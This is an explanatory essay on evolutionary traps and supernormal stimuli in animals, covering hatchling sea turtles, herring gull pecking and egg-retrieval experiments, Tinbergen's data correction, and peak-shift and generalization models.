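# Evolutionary traps and supernormal stimuli: how animals pursue proxies into harm without planning

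## Cues, evolved rules and what counts as a trap

Sea turtle hatchlings that crawl toward a street lamp instead of the sea are a classic example of an evolutionary trap, a situation in which rapid change makes a formerly reliable cue lead animals to a harmful choice. Biologists have described such traps in insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, and in choices of food, mates, nest sites and routes. In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein (2019) counted 100 species for which published studies showed both that animals liked a poor option at least as well as a better one and how the choice affected their survival or reproduction. Older laboratory research examined a related phenomenon, supernormal stimuli, which draw a stronger response than the natural stimuli for which the response evolved. Both can be explained by animals following simple rules that served their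 ancestors well, without assuming that they foresee the results.

Sea turtle hatchlings have an inborn tendency to move in the brightest direction, according to the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior*. On a natural beach, that is most often the open night sky over the ocean and its reflection in the water. Hatchlings also move away from dark silhouettes such as dunes and vegetation. They find the sea whatever the moon's phase or position, so they do not steer by it. A lamp near the beach is too weak to brighten the whole landscape, but because it is close, its direction looks far brighter than any other, and hatchlings go that way wherever the sea is. In the summer of 2020, dozens of hatchlings were found dead by a gas station at Edisto Beach, South Carolina, and a state conservationist said white lights by the beach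 had probably led them inland (Associated Press, 2020). These hatchlings were responding normally, in the same way that takes hatchlings to the water on a dark beach.

### Why animals respond to cues and not to fitness

In biology, fitness is an animal's success in surviving and leaving offspring, and no animal has a sense organ for it. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* explains that an organism cannot directly sense or control how a behaviour affects its long-term survival, so it has to work through things it can sense and control. Delay adds to the difficulty because animals have to choose before they can see the consequences that matter, as Robertson and Hutto (2006) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*. A songbird choosing a territory in spring cannot count the chicks it will raise there in summer, but it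 can see how green the foliage is. If green foliage in spring goes with plenty of insects later, birds that settle by greenness will do nearly as well as birds that knew the future.

Earlier work gives three connected reasons why selection has not produced animals that want offspring as such and work out how to have them. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* collects these reasons in discussing human preferences. First, selection acts partly by chance and over spans longer than a single life, so it cannot correct an individual's choices as they come up. Second, organisms keep meeting new situations for which selection could not have specified a response. Third, gathering and processing information uses resources, which limits the solutions that can evolve.

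Following a simple cue can leave an animal with more offspring than a fuller assessment would, even if the cue misleads it more often. Suppose the right choice yields *V* more surviving offspring than the wrong one. A rule that follows the simple cue picks the right option with probability *r*. A fuller assessment does so with a higher probability *s*, but the extra time, energy and nervous tissue it needs reduce surviving offspring by *c*. The fuller assessment is better only if (*s* − *r*)*V* > *c*. With *V* = 1, *r* = 0.98 and *s* = 1, it gains 0.02 of an offspring per choice, so the simple cue is better whenever *c* is above 0.02. Now suppose that a new road or a row of lamps cuts *r* to 0.3. The fuller assessment would gain 0.7, but the animals then alive have inherited the rule that worked better when *r* was 0.98.

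*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* draws on a model by Dunlap and Stephens in which animals should follow a cue mainly when it is reliable and the best action would be uncertain without it. In the simplest case, an animal chooses between two options with equal stakes. If it always takes the option that is more often right, it will be right with probability *p*, so it should follow a cue only if the cue's reliability, *r*, is greater than *p*. This explains why animals that evolved on islands without predators often ignore the signs of a predator, since "no danger" was nearly always the correct answer for their ancestors. It also explains why some birds disregard a warm winter and time their breeding by day length, since winter warmth was a poor guide to the coming spring when their ancestors evolved.

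A cue is a detectable feature of the world that an animal's behaviour depends on. For the hatchling, it is the brightness of each direction. A proxy is what a system responds to or pursues, as distinct from the outcome that selection or training favoured. The hatchling heads for brightness, whereas selection favoured reaching the water. In a simple animal the cue and the proxy may be nearly the same thing, but only the word "proxy" implies a comparison with an outcome.

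"Sign stimulus" is a narrower term for a simple feature, such as a coloured patch, that is enough to trigger an innate response. It comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour that Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen did much to found. In Tinbergen's classic account, a male stickleback guarding its territory attacks even a crude model of a fish if the underside is red. Because the response depends on a few features and not on the whole animal, an experimenter can exaggerate those features beyond anything in nature. If the response becomes stronger too, the exaggerated version is called a supernormal stimulus.

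### Two routes into a trap

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) gives the definition of an evolutionary trap that most later work starts from. Organisms rely on cues to make decisions about behaviour and life history. When humans suddenly alter the environment, a cue that used to lead to good outcomes may no longer do so, and organisms that keep responding to it survive or reproduce less well. An ecological trap is the special case in which the decision concerns habitat. Robertson and Hutto trace this older concept to a 1972 paper on ducks nesting among gulls, and credit Schlaepfer and colleagues with the broader term. Schlaepfer and colleagues add that a trap can drive a population extinct if its numbers fall below a critical size before the animals adapt.

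They describe two routes into a trap, which the biologist Michael Noonan illustrates in a set of university lecture notes (Noonan, in *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 2*). On one route, the original cue still sets off the normal response, but the outcome has changed. Great tits use day length to time their breeding so that their young hatch when prey is abundant. Day length has stayed the same, but warming has shifted the insects and the birds by different amounts, and the chicks now find less to eat. American robins time their migration by air temperature and have been arriving earlier at their summer grounds. The growing season there has not moved, so the wait between their arrival and the first bare ground has lengthened by 18 days. Neither cue is bad in itself, but each no longer matches the timing of the food or snowmelt the birds depend on.

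Lake sturgeon, a more recent case, begin spawning in response to water temperature and the lunar cycle, and their spawning dates have shifted over recent decades. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* describes an experiment that exposed larvae to predators in a simulated dispersal, varying prey density, light at night and incubation temperature, a proxy for larval body size. The results link the shift in spawning dates to lower survival among the offspring.

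In the other route, a new object resembles the original cue closely enough to trigger the old response in the wrong place. Sea turtles that eat jellyfish also swallow floating transparent plastic, which can block the gut and kill them. National Geographic (2013) published a photograph of a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. Such lights are too recent for selection to have removed the frogs' urge to attack them.

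The two routes are not always distinct. The hatchling's mistake can be described equally well as following its usual cue, the brightest direction, when that no longer points to the sea, or as responding to a new object, the lamp, that mimics the bright horizon. Robertson and Hutto found the two routes insufficient for ecological traps and proposed three mechanisms based on what changes in the habitat. Its attractiveness may rise while its quality stays the same, its quality may fall while its attractiveness stays the same, or both may happen at once. This classification is clearer for someone repairing a habitat because it separates attractiveness from quality, and each could be measured and altered. The two routes remain useful for asking what the animal is responding to.

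Definitions have also shifted since 2002. Robertson and Blumstein define a trap by preference, with animals favouring one option over the others available and doing worse as a result. They call this a severe trap, and use "equal-preference trap" for cases in which animals fail to distinguish between two options when one is worse for them. This definition tells field workers what to look for and sets a demanding standard of proof. It fits timing less well than food or habitat, because a great tit that breeds too late has not rejected an earlier date offered alongside the later one. Robertson and Blumstein do, however, list shifts in the timing of migration and dormancy among the possible signs of a trap.

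Animals can also be trapped without being attracted to anything. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* treats it as the same kind of error when animals avoid a good habitat that looks dangerous, or spend energy reacting to something harmless, such as passing tourists.

### Where traps and supernormal stimuli part company

Some traps are supernormal stimuli that occur in the wild, and the lamp on the beach may be one of them. But a supernormal stimulus is defined by how strongly animals respond to it, and a trap by the harm that response does to them, so either can occur without the other.

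In one of Tinbergen's experiments, a songbird that climbs onto an oversized, gaudily spotted dummy egg is responding to a supernormal stimulus. If the experimenter removes the dummy and the bird returns to its own clutch, it has lost very little. A strong artificial cue can even help. Aquatic insects fly up from rivers toward the street lamps on bridges and lay their eggs on the asphalt. One remedy Robertson and Blumstein describe is to put more lamps at the foot of the bridge to keep the insects near the water, where they lay successfully.

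Traps without exaggerated cues are also easy to find. The day length that great tits respond to is no stronger than it used to be. In one of Noonan's examples, male southern toads take immobility as a sign that a female is receptive, so they try to mate with females that cars have killed. A dead female matches the cue well enough without being a more intense version of a living one. The male gets no offspring and is exposed to traffic while he tries to mate.

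An exaggerated cue can make a trap worse, as Robertson and Hutto show with hypothetical habitats. Suppose a bird chooses where to settle by the density of shrubs, and a restoration project plants shrubs in a poor habitat until it looks just like a good one. Birds will settle in both equally, and those in the poor habitat will do badly. If the project plants shrubs even more densely, past the natural range, birds will leave the good habitat for the poor one. A trap can also form when foresters spray part of a wood and kill the insects. If the leaves look the same, birds cannot tell the sprayed part from the rest. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look fresher and greener than normal, birds will prefer the part with the least food. Robertson and Hutto expect the population to suffer more when birds prefer the poor habitat, because it draws them away from the good one. This could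 happen even without an exaggerated cue, because a poor site with a cue at the top of the natural range could attract more birds than a good site with an average one.

### Control without search

The animals in these examples can act on their cues without predicting what will happen next. A household thermostat works the same way. It turns the heating on when its sensor reads below the set temperature and off when the reading rises far enough, without predicting how warm the room will be. The sensor's reading is a proxy for the warmth of the room, so a candle that heats the sensor but not the room keeps the heating off while the room goes cold. The thermostat is an example of search-free control, in which a system responds to present input and its internal state without generating and comparing possible courses of action.

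A planner heating the house would instead use a model of how the rooms gain and lose heat to predict the results of several heating schedules for the night, then carry out the one with the best predicted result. If it noticed the candle and had a decent model, it could discount the false reading. But planning alone does not solve the problem of proxies. A planner that scored its schedules by the reading at the sensor, and could move a candle, might choose to warm the sensor. Whether a system arrives at its behaviour by planning or by search-free control is a separate question from whether it is aiming at the right thing.

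*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* distinguishes a taxis, a fixed response such as moving up a chemical gradient, from rewarded behaviour, in which an animal will perform some arbitrary action to obtain the stimulus. It uses the term "goal" only for the second. The distinction is useful, but having a goal in this sense does not require planning. A rat can learn to press a lever because pressing was rewarded before, without comparing imagined futures, so its control is still search-free. A hatchling does compare the brightness of different directions, but these are present inputs, not predicted outcomes.

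Machine learning has a related concept called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions even though its training signal was correct. A system that loses its competence in new conditions does not qualify. Tracking and experiments are needed to determine whether an animal stays competent in this sense. A turtle hatchling that crawls straight to a lamp instead of the sea shows something like competent pursuit, but one that misses the sea because it wanders in circles does not.

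## Experiments with artificial beaks and eggs

A hungry herring gull chick pecks at its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. Watching this in a colony does not reveal which feature the chick is responding to, because the bill is long, thin and yellow, has a red patch near the tip, and belongs to a white head that moves and calls. To separate these features, ethologists built dummies that differed in only one feature, showed each for the same length of time and counted the responses. A change in the count means the animal is using that feature, while no change means it is ignoring the feature, at least over the range tested.

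Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, used results from experiments with dummies to argue that all innate behaviour depends on sign stimuli. In David Lack's experiments, an English robin holding a territory attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was brown. In Tinbergen's own work with sticklebacks, a male attacked a model posed head down, as in a threat, but courted the same model by showing it the way to his nest when it was posed head up, like a female ready to spawn.

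The method is simple but easy to get wrong. Animals lose interest in a model they have seen often, so one that appears more often than the others will seem less attractive than it is. Changing one feature can also unintentionally change another. For example, a black patch differs from a red one in brightness as well as hue. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson investigated how far the chicks' colour preferences depend on brightness.

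### The red patch on the herring gull's bill

The German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe ran the first test of the red patch in 1937, using only four newly hatched chicks. He showed them two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and one with the red patch painted yellow to match the rest of the bill. The two chicks from nests pecked 66 times at the head with the patch and 26 times at the other. The other two chicks, hatched in an incubator, also favoured the patch. Tinbergen saw that this did not show whether the chicks responded to red or to any patch that stood out against the yellow. He suggested trying other colours, and moving the patch to the base of the bill to find out whether it also guided the chicks' aim.

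Tinbergen's own experiment used cardboard heads with yellow bills and patches of various colours in various positions. In his original data, which he published in Dutch in 1948, black patches drew more pecks than red ones. The textbook version, however, is that chicks have a strong innate tendency to peck at red, which leads them to the patch on a parent's bill and so to food.

Tinbergen's data sheets survived because he left them at Leiden University when he moved to Oxford. Machteld, a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that he found discrepancies between the sheets and the published figures, and that students on his course then suggested repeating the experiment. Ten Cate's 2009 essay, *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak*, traced how successive accounts departed further from the data.

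John Whitfield described how Tinbergen adjusted his data on gull chicks' pecking in a 2009 news story for *Nature*, reposted by Talpa in *The red spot*. Tinbergen had shown the red patch much more often than any other colour, and in a paper written in 1949 he concluded that the chicks had become used to it and stopped pecking. He then compared only red and black, showing each equally often, rather than rerunning the whole experiment. The chicks pecked more at red. He used that result to correct the original data, which lowered the scores of the other colours relative to red. At first he was open about this, but in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) and *The Herring Gull's World* (1953) he left out the correction and presented the adjusted result as though he had observed it directly.

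To illustrate this kind of correction with invented numbers, suppose the first experiment gave 100 pecks at red, 120 at black and 60 at blue, and the fairer comparison gave 80 pecks at black for every 100 at red. Multiplying the black score by 80/120, or two thirds, makes it match the fairer comparison, and the same factor lowers blue from 60 to 40. Red now leads, and the order of the other colours is unchanged. The correction's weakness is that it assumes the factor worked out from black applies to every other colour, which only the full experiment could check.

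Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) carried out that full experiment sixty years later, in *Tinbergen revisited*, using replicas of the original models. When they showed red more often than the other models, it was again not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the others kept the same order as before. Tinbergen's correction implied this pattern, so he had been right about the chicks, although readers of his books could not have known that his evidence came partly from calculation.

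The replication also suggests that the preference for red is weaker than textbooks present it. If extra showings are enough to put black ahead, then chicks peck at several colours, and red's lead over the others is not large. Tinbergen (1955) told Dutch naturalists in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* that model experiments had shown that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects within reach. He did not mention black or the correction. He also included a letter from a ten-year-old girl whose younger sister had walked up to a tame young gull, which pecked the red scab on her knee.

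Another famous dummy result held up less well when the experiment was repeated. Burkhardt (2008), in *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts*, describes how Tinbergen and Lorenz pulled cardboard silhouettes along a rope over young turkeys, geese and ducks in 1937. One silhouette, with wings near one end, resembled a short-necked hawk when it moved one way and a long-necked goose when it moved the other. The turkeys gave more alarm calls at the hawk. In 1961 Lorenz's student Wolfgang Schleidt repeated the turkey experiment and found that the birds were responding to the shapes' speed, not their form. Pictures of the silhouettes still appeared on the covers of two animal behaviour textbooks later that decade.

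### The rod that beat the head

Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that herring gull chicks pecked at a higher rate at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its end than at a realistic parental bill. This is the best-known supernormal stimulus in the gull work, and the doubt about the red patch does not extend to it. Tinbergen's correction concerned how often chicks had seen one patch colour among several on the same yellow bill, not the comparison between rod and head. However, chicks tire of what they see often, which can affect results from any series of models. Tinbergen and Perdeck knew about this effect and called it "negative conditioning".

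The rest of their results are consistent with chicks responding to individual features of the parent's head. *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (Hailman, 1962) reports their finding that neither the head's shape or presence nor the shape of the bill tip affected herring gull chicks' pecking. Chicks preferred a bill with a small bump, which may have looked like food, to a plain one, and they aimed mainly at the red patch and the tip.

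Jack Hailman used the same method on laughing gulls in North Carolina in June 1959. He took chicks from their nests, held up flat cardboard models in front of them for one minute each, moving the models slightly, and counted pecks. Each chick saw one series of five models in random order and then went back to its nest. The first series varied the head, and the second varied the bill. Some chicks ignored every model, perhaps because they had just eaten or were sleepy, and Hailman excluded those that pecked at none of the first three.

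| Series | Model | Mean pecks per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Head (10 chicks) | Normal head and bill | 19.2 |
| | Irregular head, normal bill | 14.2 |
| | Bill with part of the head | 7.4 |
| | Bill alone | 7.1 |
| | Head without a bill | 1.1 |
| Bill (9 chicks) | More pointed tip | 26.9 |
| | Normal bill | 26.8 |
| | Very long and thin | 20.7 |
| | Rounded tip | 10.1 |
| | Short bill | 10.0 |

Three of the nine laughing gull chicks pecked more at the long, thin bill than at the normal one and six pecked less, but the difference in the averages was not statistically significant. With so few chicks, the long, thin bill did not draw significantly more pecks than the rounded or short bill either. Laughing gulls also differed from herring gulls in that the head affected how much the chicks pecked. A bill alone and a head alone drew 8.2 pecks in total, while a head with a bill drew 19.2, so the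 chicks responded more to the combination than to the two parts added together.

A third series compared model heads of different gull species. A detailed laughing gull head drew 23.3 pecks a minute, a herring gull head 5.9 and a ring-billed gull head 4.3. A detailed laughing gull head with white "food" in its bill drew the fewest, 1.9. Chicks often turned away from this model and tried to hide in a corner of the box, apparently frightened. A low count can therefore mean that a model set off a competing response, which observers can detect only by watching the animal as well as counting its pecks.

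Hailman's result does not refute the rod, partly because he tested a different species. In 1955 three American psychologists tested the hawk silhouette on white leghorn chickens, found no effect, and declared Tinbergen's hypothesis untenable. Tinbergen fairly replied that testing one species cannot disprove a fact about another. Hailman also used a different model, a long, thin bill on a complete head, with no white bands. His chicks ranged from newly hatched to nearly ready to fly, whereas Tinbergen and Perdeck had studied newly hatched ones, and an older chick may have learned what its parents look like. Hailman himself called the differences between species tentative for such reasons. Colour preferences also vary among related birds. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found that Arctic tern chicks pecked more at red, blue and silver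 than at other colours.

### Why a rod?

Tinbergen and Perdeck explained the response to the rod by the angle from which a chick sees its parent's bill. A newly hatched chick crouches in the nest and looks up at the bill from below, so the bill looks narrow and the patch looks like a long, thin red mark. On this view, the rod is close to what a chick usually sees, while the side view of a head that people think of as realistic is unfamiliar to it.

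Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation was that the red rod works because it looks like a bill seen from below. As far as Ross-Smith (2009) could find, in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, no one had tested this for more than half a century. Ross-Smith tested it on the lesser black-backed gull, a close relative of the herring gull with the same red patch. Working on the island of Flat Holm, Ross-Smith hatched eggs in an incubator, so that the chicks had never seen a parent, and tested 31 of them at an average age of about 23 hours. Each chick saw a cardboard head from the side, a cardboard head from underneath, and a banded red rod 3 millimetres thick. If the explanation were right, the head seen from underneath should have done well too, but the experiments gave the explanation little support.

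Ross-Smith also tested the rod's individual features with two sets of models. One set started with a normal head and added a single property of the rod: greater length, thinness, a red bill or white stripes. The other set had three of the four properties and left one out. The two sets can produce different results when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose thinness attracts chicks only when the bill is also red. Adding thinness to a yellow bill would do nothing, and an experimenter who stopped there would conclude that thinness was irrelevant. Removing thinness from a red model, however, would greatly reduce pecking. The dummy method usually varies one feature at a time, so it can miss such effects. The materials also complicated comparisons between the rod and the heads, because Ross-Smith made rods from painted knitting needles and heads from flat card.

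The explanation based on food held up somewhat better. During a chick's first week, parent gulls bring more soft food such as worms and small fish, which can be long, thin, reddish and ringed or striped, much like the rod. When Ross-Smith offered food items, chicks chose ones that shared the rod's white stripes, red colour and thinness. Conover and Miller had also found earlier that chicks gave begging calls at models that looked like real heads, but were nearly silent in front of rods, even while pecking at them hard. They concluded that the chicks took the rod for food and not for a parent.

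If so, the rod may be an exaggerated worm, not an exaggerated bill as it is usually described. The peck counts show that the rod gets more pecks than the head, but they would be the same in either case, so they don't show which natural object the response evolved for. Without knowing that, nobody can say which of the rod's features exceed the natural range.

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran had proposed a third possibility, that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works and has no advantage of its own. Ross-Smith could not rule this out. Related explanations include peak shift, in which learning to tell two stimuli apart makes an animal respond most strongly to a stimulus more extreme than the rewarded one.

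The innate preference soon changes. Ross-Smith found that inexperienced chicks pecked at a wide range of objects, then adjusted quickly as they gained experience. This may help them learn what their parents and various foods look like while competing with their siblings. A chick's preference at one day old, before a parent has fed it, therefore does not reliably predict how it would behave in the nest a few days later.

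### Bigger, greener and more speckled eggs

Adult gulls offer a different test because they already have experience with real eggs. A herring gull that finds an egg just outside its nest rolls it back in with its bill. (Greylag geese can continue this movement after the egg is gone.) Researchers can easily test a gull's preference by placing two dummy eggs near its nest and seeing which one it retrieves.

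Tinbergen's former student, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends, turned this into a research programme with his group at Groningen. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, describes paired choice tests that ran through twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Baerends made about two hundred fake eggs, including glass, square and giant ones, to use in a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The main results appeared in the second part of Baerends and Drent's *The Herring Gull and its Egg* (1982), which the psychologist Juan Delius reviewed in 1984.

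The group varied size, shape, colour and speckling separately. Dummies ranged from half to twice the length and width of a normal egg, and gulls were more likely to retrieve larger ones. The gulls also showed a weaker preference for the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the biggest dummies, based on the birds' behaviour. Caution about large, strange objects therefore limited the gulls' response to size, much as fear lowered the score of Hailman's model with food.

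Gulls preferred egg-shaped dummies to cylinders and prisms, but they still retrieved and sat on the other shapes. They preferred green backgrounds, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, even though the most common background colour of their own eggs is close to brown. The least preferred colours could also make gulls give up incubating. Gulls preferred speckles that were darker, smaller and more numerous, and backgrounds that were lighter.

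According to the university's account, however, gulls care little about colour or dots and respond instead to shape and size. The two accounts may differ partly because they reflect different measurements. A gull might accept eggs of almost any colour when it has no alternative, but still take the green one first when it has a choice. Tinbergen noted in 1948 that gulls will incubate rounded objects of many sizes and colours. But this broad acceptance cannot explain why gulls abandoned incubation with the worst colours, and Delius's summary, which follows the monograph, is more reliable on this point.

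When the researchers varied several features together, their effects appeared to add. As a formula, a gull's tendency to retrieve an egg would be

*R* = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*,

with one term each for size, shape, colour and speckling. Changing the background from brown to green then raises *R* by the same amount whether the egg is large or small, and a good colour can make up for a poor size. This is unlike Hailman's laughing gulls, for which a bill and a head together were worth more than the two apart. The comparison is loose, because pecks per minute and retrieval choices are different scales, and effects that multiply on one scale will add on another.

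If the effects add, a supernormal egg is easy to build by setting each term a little higher than in a real egg. The total will then exceed the real egg's, even though no gull has ever met that combination. The group made a dummy 50% larger than a real egg, with normal proportions, a green background and dense dark speckling, and gulls clearly preferred it to real eggs. However, standard dummies that copied natural eggs did worse than real ones, and in Delius's view the monograph did not adequately explain why. The dummies must have lacked something that mattered to the birds. That would have counted against the green dummy too, which makes the gulls' preference for it more impressive, but it also means that the four terms leave something out.

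Delius also criticised the researchers for choosing each test in the light of the last, which they called playing chess with the gulls, without recording the rules well enough for others to repeat the procedure easily. He noted that they had not matched their paints to the colour scales they had used to describe real eggs, so it is hard to say how far the dummies' green lies outside the natural range.

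Experience also affected which eggs the gulls chose. Gulls that had sat on peculiar dummies later preferred to retrieve similar ones, unless this conflicted with a strong spontaneous preference. Delius thought that herring gulls, unlike some other species, are under little pressure to recognise their own eggs precisely. That would explain why a rule as loose as "larger, greener, more speckled" has done them no harm, but it does not explain why their preferences are so definite, which Delius also found surprising.

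### Butterflies and flicker

Experience may partly explain some of the gulls' preferences, but an experiment on butterflies tested a feature that no animal could have met in nature. Dietrich Magnus (1958) studied silver-washed fritillaries, orange and black butterflies whose males fly up to passing females. He replaced the female with a turning drum that carried a wing-like pattern, so that he could vary the rate of flicker independently of colour and size. Males preferred flicker faster than any female's wings can produce. A male that simply favours faster flicker will do well enough among real females, because none of them can beat her wings fast enough for this preference to mislead him.

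None of these experiments was designed to measure how much the preference harms animals in the wild, where the dummies may have no counterpart. To show that the preference for large green eggs is a trap, researchers would have to find herring gulls sitting on objects already in the colony while their own eggs go cold, and count how many of those eggs fail to hatch.

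## Mathematical models of why animals prefer exaggerated or harmful stimuli

A herring gull that retrieves a huge green dummy before its own egg has a preference that extends beyond anything its ancestors encountered. Modeling this behavior requires describing the shape a preference takes outside the range in which selection or learning formed it. A sea turtle that swallows a plastic bag may have no such preference, only a rule that worked when nearly everything that looked like a jellyfish was one. Its mistake needs a different model, one of how often a cue must be right for acting on it to benefit the animal.

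### Selection on one side only

The psychologist John Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, gave a simple explanation for mistakes like the gull's preference for oversized eggs. Selection can act only on choices that animals face. Gulls encounter many objects smaller than an egg, such as pebbles and bits of shell, and would waste time sitting on them. But if oversized eggs never occurred, a preference for them would not have harmed a gull.

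A gull whose natural eggs are never longer than 80 millimetres could follow either of two rules. An egg's attractiveness could rise with length up to 80 millimetres and then fall, or it could keep rising. Both rules produce the same choice between any two natural eggs, so birds following either one leave the same number of chicks. Selection therefore cannot favour the first rule unless the birds encounter longer objects, such as a 120-millimetre dummy egg placed beside the nest.

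This explains why the preference persisted, but not why gulls have it. Gulls that were indifferent to length above 80 millimetres would have done just as well, so something must have favoured a preference for even larger eggs. The harm from mistaking small objects, such as pebbles, for eggs could explain it. A gull that judges size imperfectly will make fewer of these mistakes if its preference is shifted towards larger sizes, and no harm from choosing large objects counteracts that shift.

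### Peak shift

Psychologists have measured a similar bias in animals that learn which of two stimuli brings food. They plot a generalization gradient, a curve that shows how response strength changes as a stimulus departs from a familiar one. Staddon's textbook chapter *Stimulus Control and Performance* describes a classic experiment that Hanson published in 1959. One group of pigeons got food for pecking a key lit with green light of 550 nanometres. When Hanson tested them with other colours, they pecked most at 550. Another group had the same training but also saw a slightly yellower light, at 570 nanometres, that never brought food. These birds later pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour that had never brought them food. This movement of the strongest response past the rewarded colour, away from the unrewarded one, is called peak shift.

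Staddon derives the shift from two bell-shaped curves. The tendency to peck spreads from the rewarded colour to similar colours. The unrewarded colour encourages the bird to do other things, such as pacing or turning away, and that tendency spreads to similar colours too. Because the bird has limited time, the other activities take away from pecking. To see the effect, put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, give both curves the same width, and let the unrewarded one count half as much. The response to a stimulus at *x* is then

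*f*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2).

The rewarded stimulus scores *f*(0) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.607, or about 0.70. The first curve is flat at its top, so a small step to the right of 0 costs almost nothing. The second curve is falling steeply there, so the same step removes some of the subtraction. The response keeps rising until the two slopes cancel, which happens when

*x* = 0.5(*x* + 1)·exp(−*x* − 0.5).

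The solution is near *x* = 0.29, where the response is about 0.74. Every stimulus between 0 and about 0.6 gets a stronger response than the one that brought food. The response then drops to 0.54 at *x* = 1 and 0.13 at *x* = 2, so the animal prefers stimuli that are only slightly exaggerated.

The peak should shift less when the unrewarded stimulus is further from the rewarded one. If the unrewarded stimulus moves from −1 to −2, the peak falls back to about 0.11, and at −3 it is only 0.02 from the rewarded stimulus. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, by Ghirlanda and Enquist, shows the same pattern in data from Hanson, who varied the unrewarded wavelength and found larger shifts when the two colours were closer. The shift should also depend on learning to tell apart two stimuli on the same scale. Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone but not to silence.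 Silence is equally unlike every tone, so it should not push the peak either way, and the birds responded most at or near 1,000 hertz.

The formula also predicts that the weakest response will shift to near −1.9, well beyond the unrewarded stimulus at −1. Hanson's data showed little of this effect because the birds hardly pecked at the unrewarded colour, so their pecking had little room to fall further. In 1965, Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding pigeons for pecking at 19 different colours, which raised their pecking across the whole range. He then rewarded one colour and not another, and the lowest point did shift, although some counts were still close to zero.

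The formula also makes Staddon's evolutionary argument more precise. If unrewarded stimuli at −1 and +1 each contribute half of the subtraction, the peak returns to 0, so an overshoot occurs only if the penalty is heavier on one side. If selection works like this kind of learning, birds that regularly lose chicks by accepting foreign eggs larger than their own should have a weaker preference for oversized eggs, or none.

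Peak shift also occurs in species other than pigeons. Young zebra finches learn from their parents' appearance how to tell the sexes apart. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite a study by Vos in which males preferred a beak colour that differed from their mother's in the direction away from their father's. In bumblebees the effect can be small. In one experiment in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bees visited a colour on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded colour itself. People often notice a rule relating the stimuli, such as "choose the greener one", and apply it to new cases, which can look like peak shift but has a different cause. According to *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, peak shift emerges in conditions that make such rules hard to use.

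### Why some preferences have no peak

Peak shift does not easily explain preferences for the largest supernormal stimuli. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) describes it as a directional but limited preference, yet the gulls at Groningen clearly preferred a dummy 50% larger than a real egg. Ghirlanda and Enquist also point out that adding and subtracting bell curves gives wrong predictions for pigeons that have learned that two or three different colours bring food. Experimenters also often find that responses rise steadily with loudness or brightness, a pattern that no combination of such curves produces.

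Their alternative starts with the sense organs. They represent a stimulus as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the activity of each receptor cell. To find how much two stimuli overlap, they multiply the two activities for each cell and add up the products. Writing the overlap of *s* and *t* as *s*·*t*, they rank any new stimulus *s* by

*d*(*s*) = *s*·*s*₊ − *s*·*s*₋,

where *s*₊ is the stimulus that the animal responds to and *s*₋ is the one that it does not. A higher *d* means a stronger response.

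If a single receptor has an activity of 0.5 for the positive stimulus and 0.2 for the negative one, then *d*(*s*) = 0.3*s*. The positive stimulus scores 0.15, and a brighter one that raises the receptor's activity to 0.9 scores 0.27. The score keeps rising with brightness until the receptor reaches its maximum activity. With many receptors, the score also rises along the straight line from the negative stimulus through the positive one and beyond, until the receptors reach their limits.

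Unlike changing a light's intensity, changing its wavelength shifts activity from some receptors to others and leaves the total about the same. Past a certain point, a new colour excites too few of the receptors that the positive stimulus excites, and *d* falls. In the model, responding therefore peaks a limited distance from the positive stimulus for colour or pitch, but rises steadily with intensity.

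An experiment with rats provides a good test of whether responding rises steadily away from the negative stimulus, be it toward louder or quieter sounds. Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) rewarded some rats at 78 decibels and not at 87, and others the other way round. In both groups, responding rose from the unrewarded loudness toward the rewarded one. Ghirlanda and Enquist also cite Tinbergen's experiments with grayling butterflies, in which males pursued dummy females more often the darker the dummies were.

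Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from psychology and ethology. They found the same two kinds of response gradient in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, for both learned and inherited responses. When stimuli differ in how a constant amount of stimulation is arranged, responses peak close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to that stimulus. When stimuli differ in intensity, some new ones draw a considerably stronger response than the familiar one. Ghirlanda and Enquist found no difference in principle between the biases that psychologists call peak shift and those that ethologists call supernormal stimulation.

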